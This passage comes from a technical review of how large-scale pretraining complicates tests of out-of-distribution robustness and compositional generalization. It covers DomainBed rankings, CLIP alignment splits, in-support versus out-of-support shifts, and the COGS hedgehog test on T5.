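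To check the link with ImageNet, Yu and colleagues measured the distance of some of the domains from it using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. In PACS, the distance was 128 for art, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches, and the linear probe fell short of fine-tuning by 17%, 33% and 40% respectively. All four OfficeHome domains were closer to ImageNet than any of these, and the linear probe did worse than fine-tuning only on clip art, the furthest of the four. They also froze one, two or three of the network's four blocks on four selected test domains, and accuracy rose with each additional frozen block.

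The paper calls this "test data information leakage", a strong term given that the argument does not require any test image to be in ImageNet. The evidence supports the weaker claim that, for test domains that look like ImageNet, the training domains contribute little beyond teaching the last layer which features go with which class. A benchmark that averages over such domains partly measures how little a method changes its pretrained weights.

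### Rankings without ImageNet labels

Yu and colleagues propose training from scratch or starting from self-supervised weights, which a network learns from images without labels. Training from scratch is safest, but of the benchmarks they considered, only DomainNet and NICO++ are large enough for it. They recommend self-supervised weights as more practical, because the reversal between linear probing and fine-tuning then disappears. With MoCo-v2, a self-supervised method, linear probing scored 43.4% on OfficeHome and fine-tuning scored 57.3%. Switching to a smaller or larger network with supervised weights did not remove the reversal.

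Self-supervised pretraining may not remove much exposure to photographs, because the network still learns from ImageNet's images. It doesn't learn from the labels, so its features are harder for a linear classifier to separate into classes. A linear probe on SimCLR, another self-supervised method, reached only 11.8% accuracy on OfficeHome. A probe that inaccurate would do worse than fine-tuning whether or not the pretraining images resembled the test images.

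Training from scratch gives cleaner evidence. The table compares ERM from scratch on DomainNet with fine-tuning from supervised ImageNet weights, by percent accuracy on each held-out domain.

| Test domain | From scratch | From ImageNet weights | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 42.9 | 59.0 | +16.1 |
| Sketch | 40.8 | 50.5 | +9.7 |
| Painting | 37.2 | 45.9 | +8.7 |
| Clip art | 53.6 | 62.0 | +8.4 |
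| Infographics | 12.5 | 19.0 | +6.5 |
| Quickdraw | 12.8 | 12.6 | −0.2 |

ImageNet weights helped most on photographs and not at all on rough doodles. The comparison is inexact because the networks trained from scratch had one fewer training domain and many more training steps. Neither difference would obviously favour photographs, though, so the pattern probably comes from ImageNet.

Yu and colleagues ranked ten methods again with self-supervised weights. On a ResNet-50, RSC, which pushes a network towards features that are harder to learn, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr fell from third to eighth and SagNet from fourth to ninth, both below plain ERM. Those two methods are designed to find what stays constant across domains. SWAD stayed first. When networks were trained from scratch, SWAD also led on DomainNet, but Mixup, which blends training images, beat it on NICO++ by 58.8%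 to 55.3%.

The changes in rank make the differences in score look larger than they are. With self-supervised weights, the methods ranked fifth to ninth scored within 0.7 points of one another, and the reported uncertainty on a single benchmark was sometimes more than a point. RSC led ERM by 2.2 points on the ResNet-50 but by only 0.2 on a vision transformer, where RSC also came second.

The new protocol changed more than the weights. On the larger benchmarks, the researchers held out two test domains at a time, because tuning a method to several test domains at once is harder than tuning it to one. They trained 12 models per setting instead of 60. For one method, MMD, they also changed the range of settings because training had otherwise failed to make progress, and this change may well explain MMD's rise from tenth place to fifth.

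Method rankings with supervised weights had a rank correlation of 0.261 with rankings from scratch, compared with 0.576 and 0.600 for the two kinds of self-supervised weights. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that self-supervised weights are the better substitute for training from scratch. But with only ten methods, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and all three are lower. It seems safe to conclude that the ranking depends on the starting weights, but it is still unclear which weights give the right ranking.

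### Should the test match how people use the methods?

One objection to evaluating methods from scratch is that hardly anyone deploys an image classifier trained that way. Yu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and accept that anyone who simply wants high accuracy should use the strongest weights available. On NICO++, ERM scored 77.5% when it started from supervised ImageNet weights and 49.1% when it was trained from scratch.

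The objection is decisive when choosing a method for a particular pretrained model. A method that works when training from scratch can make a pretrained model worse. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with domain-adversarial training, a classic technique that trains a network to produce features that don't reveal which domain an image came from. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because it removed what CLIP had learned about different styles, much of which was useful.

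But many domain generalization papers aim to show that a method learns something general from its training domains, and the pretrained score is weak evidence for that claim. The claim matters most where pretraining helps little, as with the doodles. Improvement under both protocols, as with SWAD, is better evidence than improvement only when starting from ImageNet weights. Researchers who use pretrained weights could also report the accuracy of those weights before fine-tuning, so that readers can see what the method added.

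### Dividing the test by what CLIP already handles

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They keep the pretrained weights, since the leading methods now start from CLIP, and divide the test images instead. Their alignment score uses CLIP before any fine-tuning. If u(x) is the embedding of an image x, and v(y) is the embedding of the phrase "A photo of a" followed by its true class y, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

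s(x, y) = ⟨u(x), v(y)⟩ / (‖u(x)‖ · ‖v(y)‖)

They computed it for five DomainBed datasets with an OpenCLIP model pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. Images scoring below 0.15 often had wrong labels, and images scoring above 0.4 often had the class name written in them, so they dropped both groups. They called the remaining images "in-pretraining" if they scored above 0.21 and "out-of-pretraining" if they scored below it. They chose 0.21 because accuracy after fine-tuning begins to climb there, though they describe the choice as somewhat subjective.

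The researchers trained each method on the full training domains and tested it on the two parts separately. For comparison, they trained an oracle on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested it on the remaining 20%. The table gives average accuracy in percent and how many points it falls below the oracle's.

| Method | What it does | In-pretraining | Below oracle | Out-of-pretraining | Below oracle |
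|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | no fine-tuning | 79.0 | 12.0 | 48.1 | 27.7 |
| CORAL | matches features across domains | 70.6 | 20.4 | 45.8 | 30.0 |
| ERM | plain fine-tuning | 71.1 | 19.9 | 47.0 | 28.8 |
| LP-FT | trains the last layer first | 72.0 | 19.0 | 47.7 | 28.1 |
| SAGM | seeks weights where small changes barely affect the loss | 73.2 | 17.8 | 46.9 | 28.9 |
| Attention tuning | trains only the attention layers | 78.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 | 24.0 |
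| SWAD | averages weights over a chosen interval | 78.6 | 12.4 | 51.1 | 24.7 |
| MPA | averages weights after a warm-up | 79.8 | 11.2 | 53.0 | 22.8 |
| VL2V-SD | trains the model to reproduce CLIP's outputs | 81.6 | 9.4 | 53.7 | 22.1 |
| MIRO | keeps features close to CLIP's | 81.7 | 9.3 | 52.4 | 23.4 |
| MIRO + SWAD | combines the two | 83.6 | 7.4 | 55.3 | 20.5 |
| MIRO + MPA | combines the two | 84.1 | 6.9 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
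| CLIPood | averages its weights with CLIP's and uses the text encoder | 84.7 | 6.3 | 57.1 | 18.7 |
| Oracle | also trains on the test domain | 91.0 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 |

Plain fine-tuning made CLIP perform worse than zero-shot CLIP, and most of the methods that clearly beat zero-shot CLIP do so by staying close to its weights, features or outputs. On the in-pretraining images of PACS, zero-shot CLIP beat even the oracle, 98.5% to 97.8%. CLIPood scores highest on the full benchmark, but on out-of-pretraining images it only ties with a combination of two older methods. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new, general ones from the training domains.

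The paper's own figures suggest a milder conclusion, that fine-tuning taught the network something about images that CLIP handled badly, although a large shortfall remained. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, CLIPood gained 9.0 points on out-of-pretraining images and 5.7 on in-pretraining images. On out-of-pretraining images from PACS, it corrected 62 of CLIP's 160 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. On in-pretraining images from PACS, it corrected 70 mistakes and introduced 179.

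Teterwak and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and got 7.6% on DomainNet, which they cite as further evidence that methods learn little from the training domains alone. Yu and colleagues got 33.3% with the same kind of network and plain ERM, after raising the learning rates and training for 60,000 steps. The lower figure is therefore probably due more to the training run than to the data.

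### Does the alignment score measure exposure or ease?

The score measures how well the pretrained model matches an image to its correct class name, although the label "out-of-pretraining" suggests images unlike anything in the pretraining data. Zero-shot CLIP chooses the class name with the highest cosine similarity to the image, so a high score for the true class makes a correct answer likely before any fine-tuning. Methods that stay close to CLIP will keep those answers, so it is not very surprising that the score predicts accuracy after fine-tuning.

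The oracle is the best check on whether low-scoring images are simply hard, because its training data include the test domain. It fell by 15.2 points between the two parts, while CLIPood fell by 27.6. Much of that difference comes from TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera images on which the oracle was far ahead throughout. Averaged over the other four datasets, CLIPood fell from 90.0% to 66.4% and the oracle fell from 90.4% to 74.0%, a drop about 70% as large as CLIPood's.

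Small objects and wrong labels are among the reasons for the difficulty. On every dataset except TerraIncognita, images tend to score higher when the object takes up more of the picture. In OfficeHome, for instance, photographs of beds tended to score low when they showed a whole child's bedroom. To check the labels, the researchers looked at samples of 100 images with scores from 0.15 to 0.20, a range that covers nearly all of the scores that count as out-of-pretraining. They found 23% mislabelled in TerraIncognita, 12% in OfficeHome and 11% in DomainNet.

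The pattern was nearly the same with a different pretrained model. DINOv2 learns from images without any text, yet on the OfficeHome split made with OpenCLIP's scores, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 58.9%, while OpenCLIP's fell from 90.7% to 60.0%. Teterwak and colleagues attribute the similar drops to the similar web data used to pretrain both models. The drops could also be similar because the scores picked out images that are difficult for any model.

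To measure exposure directly, Teterwak and colleagues searched LAION for the nearest neighbours of the test images, and found exact duplicates. When they split the test images by similarity to their nearest neighbour, the two groups had average accuracies of about 76% and 70%, a much smaller gap than the alignment score produces. They suggest that a similar image in the crawl may not help if its caption is unrelated to the class. An image can therefore count as out-of-pretraining even when it is in the pretraining data.

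Teterwak and colleagues say they make no assumption about how alignment arises and treat it as a measure of how well the model has learned an example. Read that way, the split is useful because it separates cases where a method only has to preserve an answer from cases where it has to find one. But the split depends on the pretrained model, so using each model's own scores would give two models different test sets. The split also can't show that any image is new to the model.

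### CLIP on 33 datasets

A test could instead use a wider range of data and measure how far each dataset is from the training data. Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 datasets, including handwritten digits, car models, satellite images and tissue slides. They gave each dataset an OOD score relative to ImageNet by averaging an image score and a text score. The image score comes from a network designed to be less certain about inputs far from its training data. They computed the text score by giving CLIP the class names from both the dataset and ImageNet, then adding up the probability it assigned to the dataset's own names.

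Fine-tuning helped less on datasets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.756. On the datasets furthest from ImageNet, every method that fine-tuned the whole network did worse than zero-shot CLIP. Methods that trained only a small add-on, such as learned prompts, still gained 1 or 2 points there.

The text part alone had a correlation of −0.608, and the image part alone only −0.099. The score therefore seems to track new classes more than new kinds of image, so it measures something different from the change of style in PACS. Its reference distribution is ImageNet, the training data, so it doesn't show whether CLIP's pretraining data included such images. A fall below zero-shot accuracy means that CLIP lost some of the ability it had on those datasets before fine-tuning.

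### Is an unlearned domain the same as an unseen one?

For this reason Son and colleagues repeated the test with their unlearned CLIP model. They had tried to erase DomainNet from this model by making the encoder process its images as if they were random noise. They chose DomainNet because it was not among the 33 test datasets, and erasing those would have penalised methods that stay close to the pretrained weights.

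Some of those methods then did badly on renditions. After unlearning, for example, MIRO raised accuracy on ImageNet from 48.8% to 74.1% but lowered it on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 52.7% to 33.2%. Accuracy on the more distant datasets also fell without unlearning, so unlearning doesn't fully explain the drop.

Son and colleagues' method, CLIP-DCA, trains the encoder to distinguish styles but keeps style out of the final decision. It reached 62.2% on ImageNet-R, against 52.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, CLIP-DCA also trained on the general captioned images from the unlearning step. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 57.5% with the same images, so about half of CLIP-DCA's lead came from the extra data.

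These results would measure performance on unseen domains only if the unlearned model behaved like one that had never been trained on them. On ImageNet-Sketch the procedure removed too little, since accuracy barely changed. It seems to have removed too much on DomainNet's doodles, where accuracy fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, which is what guessing among 345 classes would give. The ResNet-50 that Yu and colleagues trained from scratch had seen no doodles and still scored 12.8%, because what it had learned from other styles carried over. Training a network to treat doodles as noise teaches it something false about them, which hurts its accuracy more than never having seen them.

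Unlearning also reduced the model's average accuracy on the 33 datasets from 51.1% to 45.5%, while the control, which trained only on the captioned images, lost only 1.4 points. Later fine-tuning therefore started from a model that was weaker overall and had less knowledge of particular styles.

Low accuracy on sketches doesn't prove that the model has lost its knowledge of them, either. The encoder's earlier layers may still represent sketches well, and fine-tuning might quickly restore the lost accuracy. A model that had never seen sketches would have to learn to represent them from scratch. The two models could have the same accuracy before fine-tuning but respond very differently to the methods being tested.

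Son and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained without the domain. The models trained on LAION-Natural would allow this comparison for renditions. A researcher could unlearn renditions in a model trained on ordinary LAION data, fine-tune it and a LAION-Natural model in the same way, and check whether they gain equally from a small number of sketches.

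## Which failures under shift can pretraining correct?

Pretraining can make an ImageNet classifier much more robust on sketches yet add almost nothing on ImageNet-V2. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024; journal version 2025), Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry compared 55 existing pretrained models with the trend line of 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models were far above the line on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, the best was only 1.80 points above it, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. They attribute this difference to models failing under shift for different reasons, only some of which pretraining helps with.

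### Failing to extrapolate and following a bias

A model fails to extrapolate when it badly handles something in the test inputs that the training data lacked. For example, a classifier trained on daytime photographs may fail on ones taken at night.

A model follows a bias when it relies on a pattern that held in the training data but does not hold in the test data. Suppose 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A classifier will probably rely partly on the setting, and it will make mistakes if most of the test cats are outdoors. The training data also included some outdoor cats, so nothing in that test is new.

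A model can therefore fail to extrapolate only under an out-of-support shift, while a bias can cause errors under an in-support shift. "Support" here refers to the training data, so night photographs that are absent from it count as out-of-support even if the pretraining data contained many of them.

### What fine-tuning overwrites in a linear model

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, each label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w · x, where w is a list of weights. Training minimises the loss

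L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · (w · x)))

over the training examples. The argument needs two assumptions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer than d dimensions, so that some features or combinations of features never appear. The loss must also have a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would then always reduce the loss further. The proof has four steps:

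1. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so each step of gradient descent moves the weights in a direction inside W.
2. The part of the weights perpendicular to W therefore never changes.
3. Inside W the loss is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum there, w*, and gradient descent reaches it from any start.
4. The final weights are the sum of the two parts:

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

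The training data alone determine w*. Pretraining affects the final weights w only through the initial weights w_init, and training preserves only the part of w_init perpendicular to W. That part contributes nothing to w · x when the test input x is in W, so a pretrained model and a model trained from scratch make the same predictions on such inputs. They can differ only on inputs outside W.

In an example with invented numbers, the classifier sees three features of a photograph: the animal's shape (+1 for dog-like, −1 for cat-like), the setting (+1 for outdoors, −1 for indoors) and the lighting (1 at night, 0 by day). Shape matches the true animal 80% of the time. In the training data, setting matches it 90% of the time, the two cues are independent given the animal, and every photograph was taken by day. The best weight for each cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right, or ln(0.8/0.2)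 = 1.39 for shape and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for setting.

Now suppose pretraining used photographs in which setting and lighting were unrelated to the animal. The pretrained weights are then 1.39, 0 and 0, and the model is right 80% of the time whatever the setting. Fine-tuning raises the weight on setting to 2.20, so the model follows the setting whenever the two cues disagree. Its accuracy rises to 90% on photographs like the training data but falls to 10% if the usual settings are reversed. Fine-tuning has removed the benefit of pretraining for setting, but it leaves the weight on lighting at zero because no training photograph was taken at night. A model trained from scratch might have started with a weight of 4 on lighting, and it would then call every animal photographed at night a dog.

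The theorem covers linear classifiers trained until the loss stops falling. Linear probing comes close to this setting, but full fine-tuning also changes the features, which the theorem doesn't cover. The subspace W is also larger than the support of the training data, since it includes every weighted sum of training inputs. Treating "inside W" as "in-support" is therefore an intuition, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues then test.

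### The same test images after different training

They first built four shifts by altering ImageNet:

- Spurious tint (in-support): half of the training images have a colour tint specific to their class, and the other half have a random tint. All test images have a random tint.
- Label shift (in-support): a random half of the classes supplies 20% of the training images and 80% of the test images.
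- Unseen tint (out-of-support): the training images are unaltered, and the test images have a random tint.
- Flip (out-of-support): the training images are unaltered, and the test images are upside down.

They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, CLIP and AugReg, and compared them with a network of the same design trained from scratch. The pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on the unseen tint and the flip, but almost none on the spurious tint and the label shift. Training the last layer first, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not help with the in-support shifts.

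The two tint experiments are especially useful for choosing a definition because they differ only in their training data. They use the same pretrained networks and tint the test images in the same way, so the pretrain-test shift is the same. Pretraining improved robustness when the training images had no tint, but not when the tint was a misleading clue to the class. A definition based only on the pretraining and test data would not distinguish these two cases.

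The boundary between the two kinds of shift is gradual. When the researchers gave 90% of the training images a class-specific tint, pretraining helped somewhat. The other 10% had a random tint, so the test was almost out-of-support. A pretrained network may generalise better from these few counterexamples. The researchers relate this to a 2020 finding by Lifu Tu and co-authors that pretrained language models have the same advantage.

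### Dividing real test sets

Real shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues divided three ImageNet test sets into two parts each. Estimating the probability of an image directly is very hard. They estimated a ratio instead, by training a classifier to tell ImageNet images from images in the shifted set:

p_ref(x) / p_shift(x) = [P(ref | x) / P(shift | x)] · [P(shift) / P(ref)]

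The ratio's first factor comes from the classifier's output and the second from the sizes of the two sets. The ImageNet-Sketch calculation used 100,000 ImageNet images and 50,889 sketches. If the classifier gives an image a 25% chance of coming from ImageNet, the ratio is (0.25/0.75) × 0.509, or about 0.17. Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support, so this one would too.

| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Robustness gain from pretraining |
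|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | very small on both parts |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | small in-support, much larger out-of-support |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | small in-support, much larger out-of-support |

The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. To account for this, the researchers reweighted them to match the difficulty of the in-support images, measured by how many of the models trained from scratch got each image wrong. The gains on sketches and renditions shrank but were still much larger than the in-support gains.

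These results support the rule, but the in-support evidence on sketches is thin. It comes from only 162 images, so the accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of about 4 points. The ImageNet-V2 split is also odd because people can hardly tell its two parts apart. The classifier may have used small traces of how each set was collected. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops on ImageNet-V2 because the examples are harder, not because models extrapolate poorly. If so, pretraining would have little to correct on either part.

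Sketches are outside the support of ImageNet, but many of the 55 models were pretrained on web images that probably included sketches. Some of what looks like extrapolation from ImageNet may therefore depend on similar images in the pretraining data, as with CLIP in the LAION-Natural experiments.

### Correcting the training data

If a bias comes from the training data, better training data should remove it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model can do well on average by using gender as a clue. They measured robustness by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch.

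They then made a much smaller training set by using an image editor to change the hair in photographs of women from blond to another colour or the reverse, which gave pairs of images that differed in almost nothing but hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on only 64 of these images was accurate and robust, and more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on the full collection. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust but much less accurate, even with many more examples. Sixty-four unedited photographs of women, half of them blond, also worked well with CLIP, though less well than the edited pairs.

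The linear model suggests why fine-tuning on a dataset with no men can improve performance on men. Gender doesn't vary in the dataset, so it provides no signal for changing how the pretrained model uses gender, and what the model learned about gender in pretraining stays in place.

The short training run may also explain part of the gain. The curated images fit in one batch, so 16 passes over them take 16 updates, compared with thousands for the full collection. A CLIP model that starts as a zero-shot classifier and changes little will keep much of its original behaviour. Fine-tuning CLIP for 16 updates on ordinary CelebA photographs would help separate the effect of better data from that of shorter training.

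Pretraining and correcting a bias in the data can also work together. The researchers tested models on satellite images from later years than the training images and measured accuracy in the region where it was lowest. Starting from CLIP gave some robustness, as did retraining the last layer on data balanced between regions, and doing both gave the most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, as one would expect if pretraining helped with the later years and balancing helped with the underrepresented regions.

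### Robustness during fine-tuning

The linear result describes the end of training, but earlier experiments tracked robustness during training. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues measured effective robustness after every pass over the training data. They fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, and they fine-tuned models pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, on ImageNet.

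The effective robustness of pretrained networks rose to a peak during training and then declined, while networks trained from scratch had no peak. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks. By the end of training, the gain had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, but the same network kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Effective robustness can decline while OOD accuracy rises. Both accuracies kept rising here, but OOD accuracy rose less than the trend line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy. On the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a model with 60% ID accuracy is predicted to have 47.1% OOD accuracy, and one with 80% is predicted to have 68.8%. Suppose a model has 60% ID and 51% OOD accuracy partway through fine-tuning, and 80% and 69% at the end. Its OOD accuracy has risen by 18 points, while its effective robustness has fallen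 from 3.9 points to 0.2. The finished model is still the better choice for classifying new photographs.

Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of the decline. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on that task after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning kept its accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than before. A linear probe on CLIP also had no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, although CLIP's features were unchanged. Both results fit the linear argument, in which the training data alone determine the final predictions on familiar inputs. The difference between test sets also fits, since renditions are mostly outside ImageNet's support.

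Cohen-Wang and colleagues later observed the effect of early stopping under an in-support shift. A CLIP model trained with a low learning rate or for few passes over the data kept substantial effective robustness to the spurious tint. But those settings generally lowered accuracy on both the training-like and the shifted images, so a developer choosing by accuracy would reject them.

In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Andreassen and colleagues pointed to a partial remedy, which is to average the weights of a zero-shot CLIP model with those of its fine-tuned version. This can give high accuracy on both tests and high effective robustness. It can help even when the fine-tuning data are biased, because the zero-shot model never learned from those data.

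### Which pretraining data help with new cameras?

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, tested whether pretraining helps more with extrapolation when its data resemble the test data. They used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs on which ImageNet pretraining had given a clear gain. They changed one property of the pretraining data at a time, fine-tuned on about 130,000 iWildCam images and tested on images from cameras in new places.

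| Pretraining data | Effective robustness on new cameras |
|---|---|
| 5,000 images | about the same as with no pretraining |
| 25,000 images | clearly better than with no pretraining |
| ImageNet with 232 broad classes instead of 1,000 | slightly lower than full ImageNet |
| ImageNet with 5 broad classes | lower, but well above no pretraining |
| only animals, or only objects | about equal |
| more classes, or more images per class, with the same total | equal |
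| iNaturalist, a collection of plants, animals and fungi | similar to ImageNet |
| 150,000 images from an image generator | similar to 150,000 real images |
| computer-generated fractals | lower than ImageNet, but above no pretraining |

Pretraining on objects such as furniture and vehicles made models as robust at recognising animals as pretraining on animals did. Only about 1% of ImageNet images in a checked sample had both an animal and an object label, so stray animals in the object images are unlikely to explain this. Even pretraining on fractals helped a little. Unlike in the CLIP result on sketches, the pretraining data did not need to cover the test domain. This fits Miller and colleagues' conjecture about varied viewpoints, since a network could perhaps learn to handle them from almost any varied photographs.

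Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters most, but this holds only up to a point. CLIP models pretrained on as many as 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

Robustness also did not fade on iWildCam. Over 12 passes of fine-tuning, the models stayed around the line for pretrained models, with no clear trend. This fits the linear argument if the new cameras are out-of-support.

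Pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain under an out-of-support shift, though. On DomainNet, models pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line as models trained from scratch for most pairs of training and test styles. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For this pair, merging the 1,000 pretraining classes into 232 removed nearly all of the gain, although the same change did little harm on iWildCam. Which pretraining data help therefore depends on the shift, and researchers can't yet predict this from the support alone.

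### Biases that come from pretraining

Pretraining can also introduce a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite Salman and co-authors (2022), who studied networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Tennis balls are a class in ImageNet but belong to no class in CIFAR-10, yet adding one to a picture strongly affected the fine-tuned networks. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not particularly sensitive to tennis balls. The pretrained networks kept their sensitivity because fine-tuning didn't penalize it.

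Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models for such biases zero-shot, so no fine-tuning data could overwrite them. One test, UrbanCars, shows city and country cars with matching or misleading backgrounds and objects. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Pretraining set size had correlations of 0.59 and 0.41, respectively. Models trained on one filtered collection of about 2 billion pairs averaged 78.7% in their worst group, compared with 54.1% for a web crawl of similar size. These averages cover different models, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. Still, the choice of pretraining data affects which biases a zero-shot model has, so pretraining can sometimes help with bias. The results don't show whether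 the advantage would survive fine-tuning on biased data.

For language models, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) likewise treats biases from pretraining and from fine-tuning as separate problems. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained language models further on data with weak (10%) or strong (90%) misleading patterns. The models often did worse with the stronger pattern, but not on every task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that a model can carry a pattern from its fine-tuning data over to inputs unlike any in that data. The cat and dog classifier would do this too, since a night photograph also has a setting and the classifier would still give weight to it.

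### The same data in a different order

A combined reference distribution ignores the order of training, and the linear example shows how much that can matter. Suppose there are 9 million pretraining photographs in which the setting matches the animal half the time, and 1 million training photographs in which it matches 90% of the time. In the pool it matches 54% of the time. A model can learn from these photographs in three ways, each time until the loss stops falling:

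| Order of learning | Weight on shape | Weight on setting | Accuracy with the settings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining photographs, then training photographs | 1.39 | 2.20 | 10% |
| all photographs together | 1.39 | 0.16 | 80% |
| training photographs, then pretraining photographs | 1.39 | 0 | 80% |

The pretraining pool and the test are the same in all three cases. The pool includes every kind of test photograph, with millions showing cats outdoors or dogs indoors. The first model still fails because it was last trained on data in which the setting was a good clue to the animal.

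If fine-tuning stops early, while the weight on setting is still below the weight on shape, the first model still follows shape and gets 80% right. Training order has a milder effect in real networks. Andreassen and colleagues compared two models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, one of which was then trained further on the standard version. When they fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10, the model with the extra stage reached a peak effective robustness about one point lower, even though it had been trained on everything the other had.

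## Can a pretrained language model be tested on word combinations it has not seen?

Someone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", even when hearing it for the first time. This ability to work out the meaning of a new combination from known parts is called compositional generalization. To test a language model for it, researchers need a combination that is absent from the model's training data but whose parts are present. They can easily arrange this when they train a model from scratch on a small dataset. A web crawl used for pretraining contains the parts, but it probably contains the combination too.

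### A word in a new role

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, introduced a test of this kind that researchers still use, for example in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026). A program generates English sentences from a grammar, and the model has to translate each one into a logical form that specifies who did what to whom. A training example in this format could be "A hedgehog helped a dog":

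hedgehog(x₁) AND help.agent(x₂, x₁) AND help.theme(x₂, x₄) AND dog(x₄)

The numbers give each word's position, counting from zero. The agent is the one who acts, and the theme is the one acted on. The test would then include "A dog helped a hedgehog":

dog(x₁) AND help.agent(x₂, x₁) AND help.theme(x₂, x₄) AND hedgehog(x₄)

"Hedgehog" occurs in only one of the 24,155 training examples, where it is the subject. Many other nouns occur as both subjects and objects, so a model can learn that nouns in general can fill either role. Kim and Linzen note that children can apply this pattern to new nouns at 20 months.

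COGS has 21 cases with 1,000 test sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, where a known word appears in a known structure but never appeared there in training. The other three are structural and require new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting or a phrase like "on the table" attached to a subject when it was attached only to objects in training. Kim and Linzen trained three kinds of network from scratch. They scored 96–99% on new sentences similar to those in training, but only 16–35% across the 21 cases and close to 0% on the structural ones.

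### New to which model?

In the training set, "hedgehog" occurs and objects occur, but never together:

p_train(hedgehog) > 0 and p_train(object) > 0, while p_train(hedgehog, object) = 0

If a model is trained only on COGS, none of its training sentences have a hedgehog as the object. But researchers also fine-tune pretrained models on COGS, especially Google's T5, which was first trained on C4, a crawl of mostly English web pages. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky argued in 2022 that C4 almost certainly contains sentences with a hedgehog as the object. C4 also contains the word far more than once, which breaks COGS's limit of one training example.

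They compare the problem to the wug test, in which a child sees a picture of a "wug" and has to say what two of them are called. A child who answers "wugs" must have applied a rule. If the picture showed a slug, the child might remember hearing "slugs".

COGS was meant to test whether knowing a word in one role is enough to understand it in another, and testing a model that has already read the word in both roles can't show this. A defender of the original test could reply that the pairing of sentence and logical form is still new to T5, even if the sentence is not, because T5 has never seen a logical form. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky answer that the test then measures whether a model can adapt to a task when its training data have a gap.

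The structural cases show that pretraining on similar sentences is not sufficient, though. Subjects like "the cake on the table" are common in English, so T5's pretraining data must have contained many of them. But after fine-tuning on COGS, the base-size T5 got only 5.3% of the structural cases right. Even if all its correct answers came from the one case that tests such subjects, its accuracy on that case would be only 16%.

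### Replacing the hedgehog

Kim, Linzen and Smolensky restored the control by replacing the held-out words in both the sentences and the logical forms. In their first experiment, they replaced "hedgehog" with a random string such as "dvalcxw" or a string of alternating consonants and vowels such as "bahufowu". They searched C4 to confirm that the strings were absent. T5's accuracy on the full set of 21 cases fell from about 83% to between 64% and 69%.

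T5 still splits such a string into pieces it knows, which may be single letters. A second experiment replaced each held-out word with a new vocabulary entry, which had its own embedding (a list of numbers) and could not have appeared in the pretraining text. Accuracy fell to 32% when the new embeddings started from random values, and to about 6% when they started from the average of the existing embeddings.

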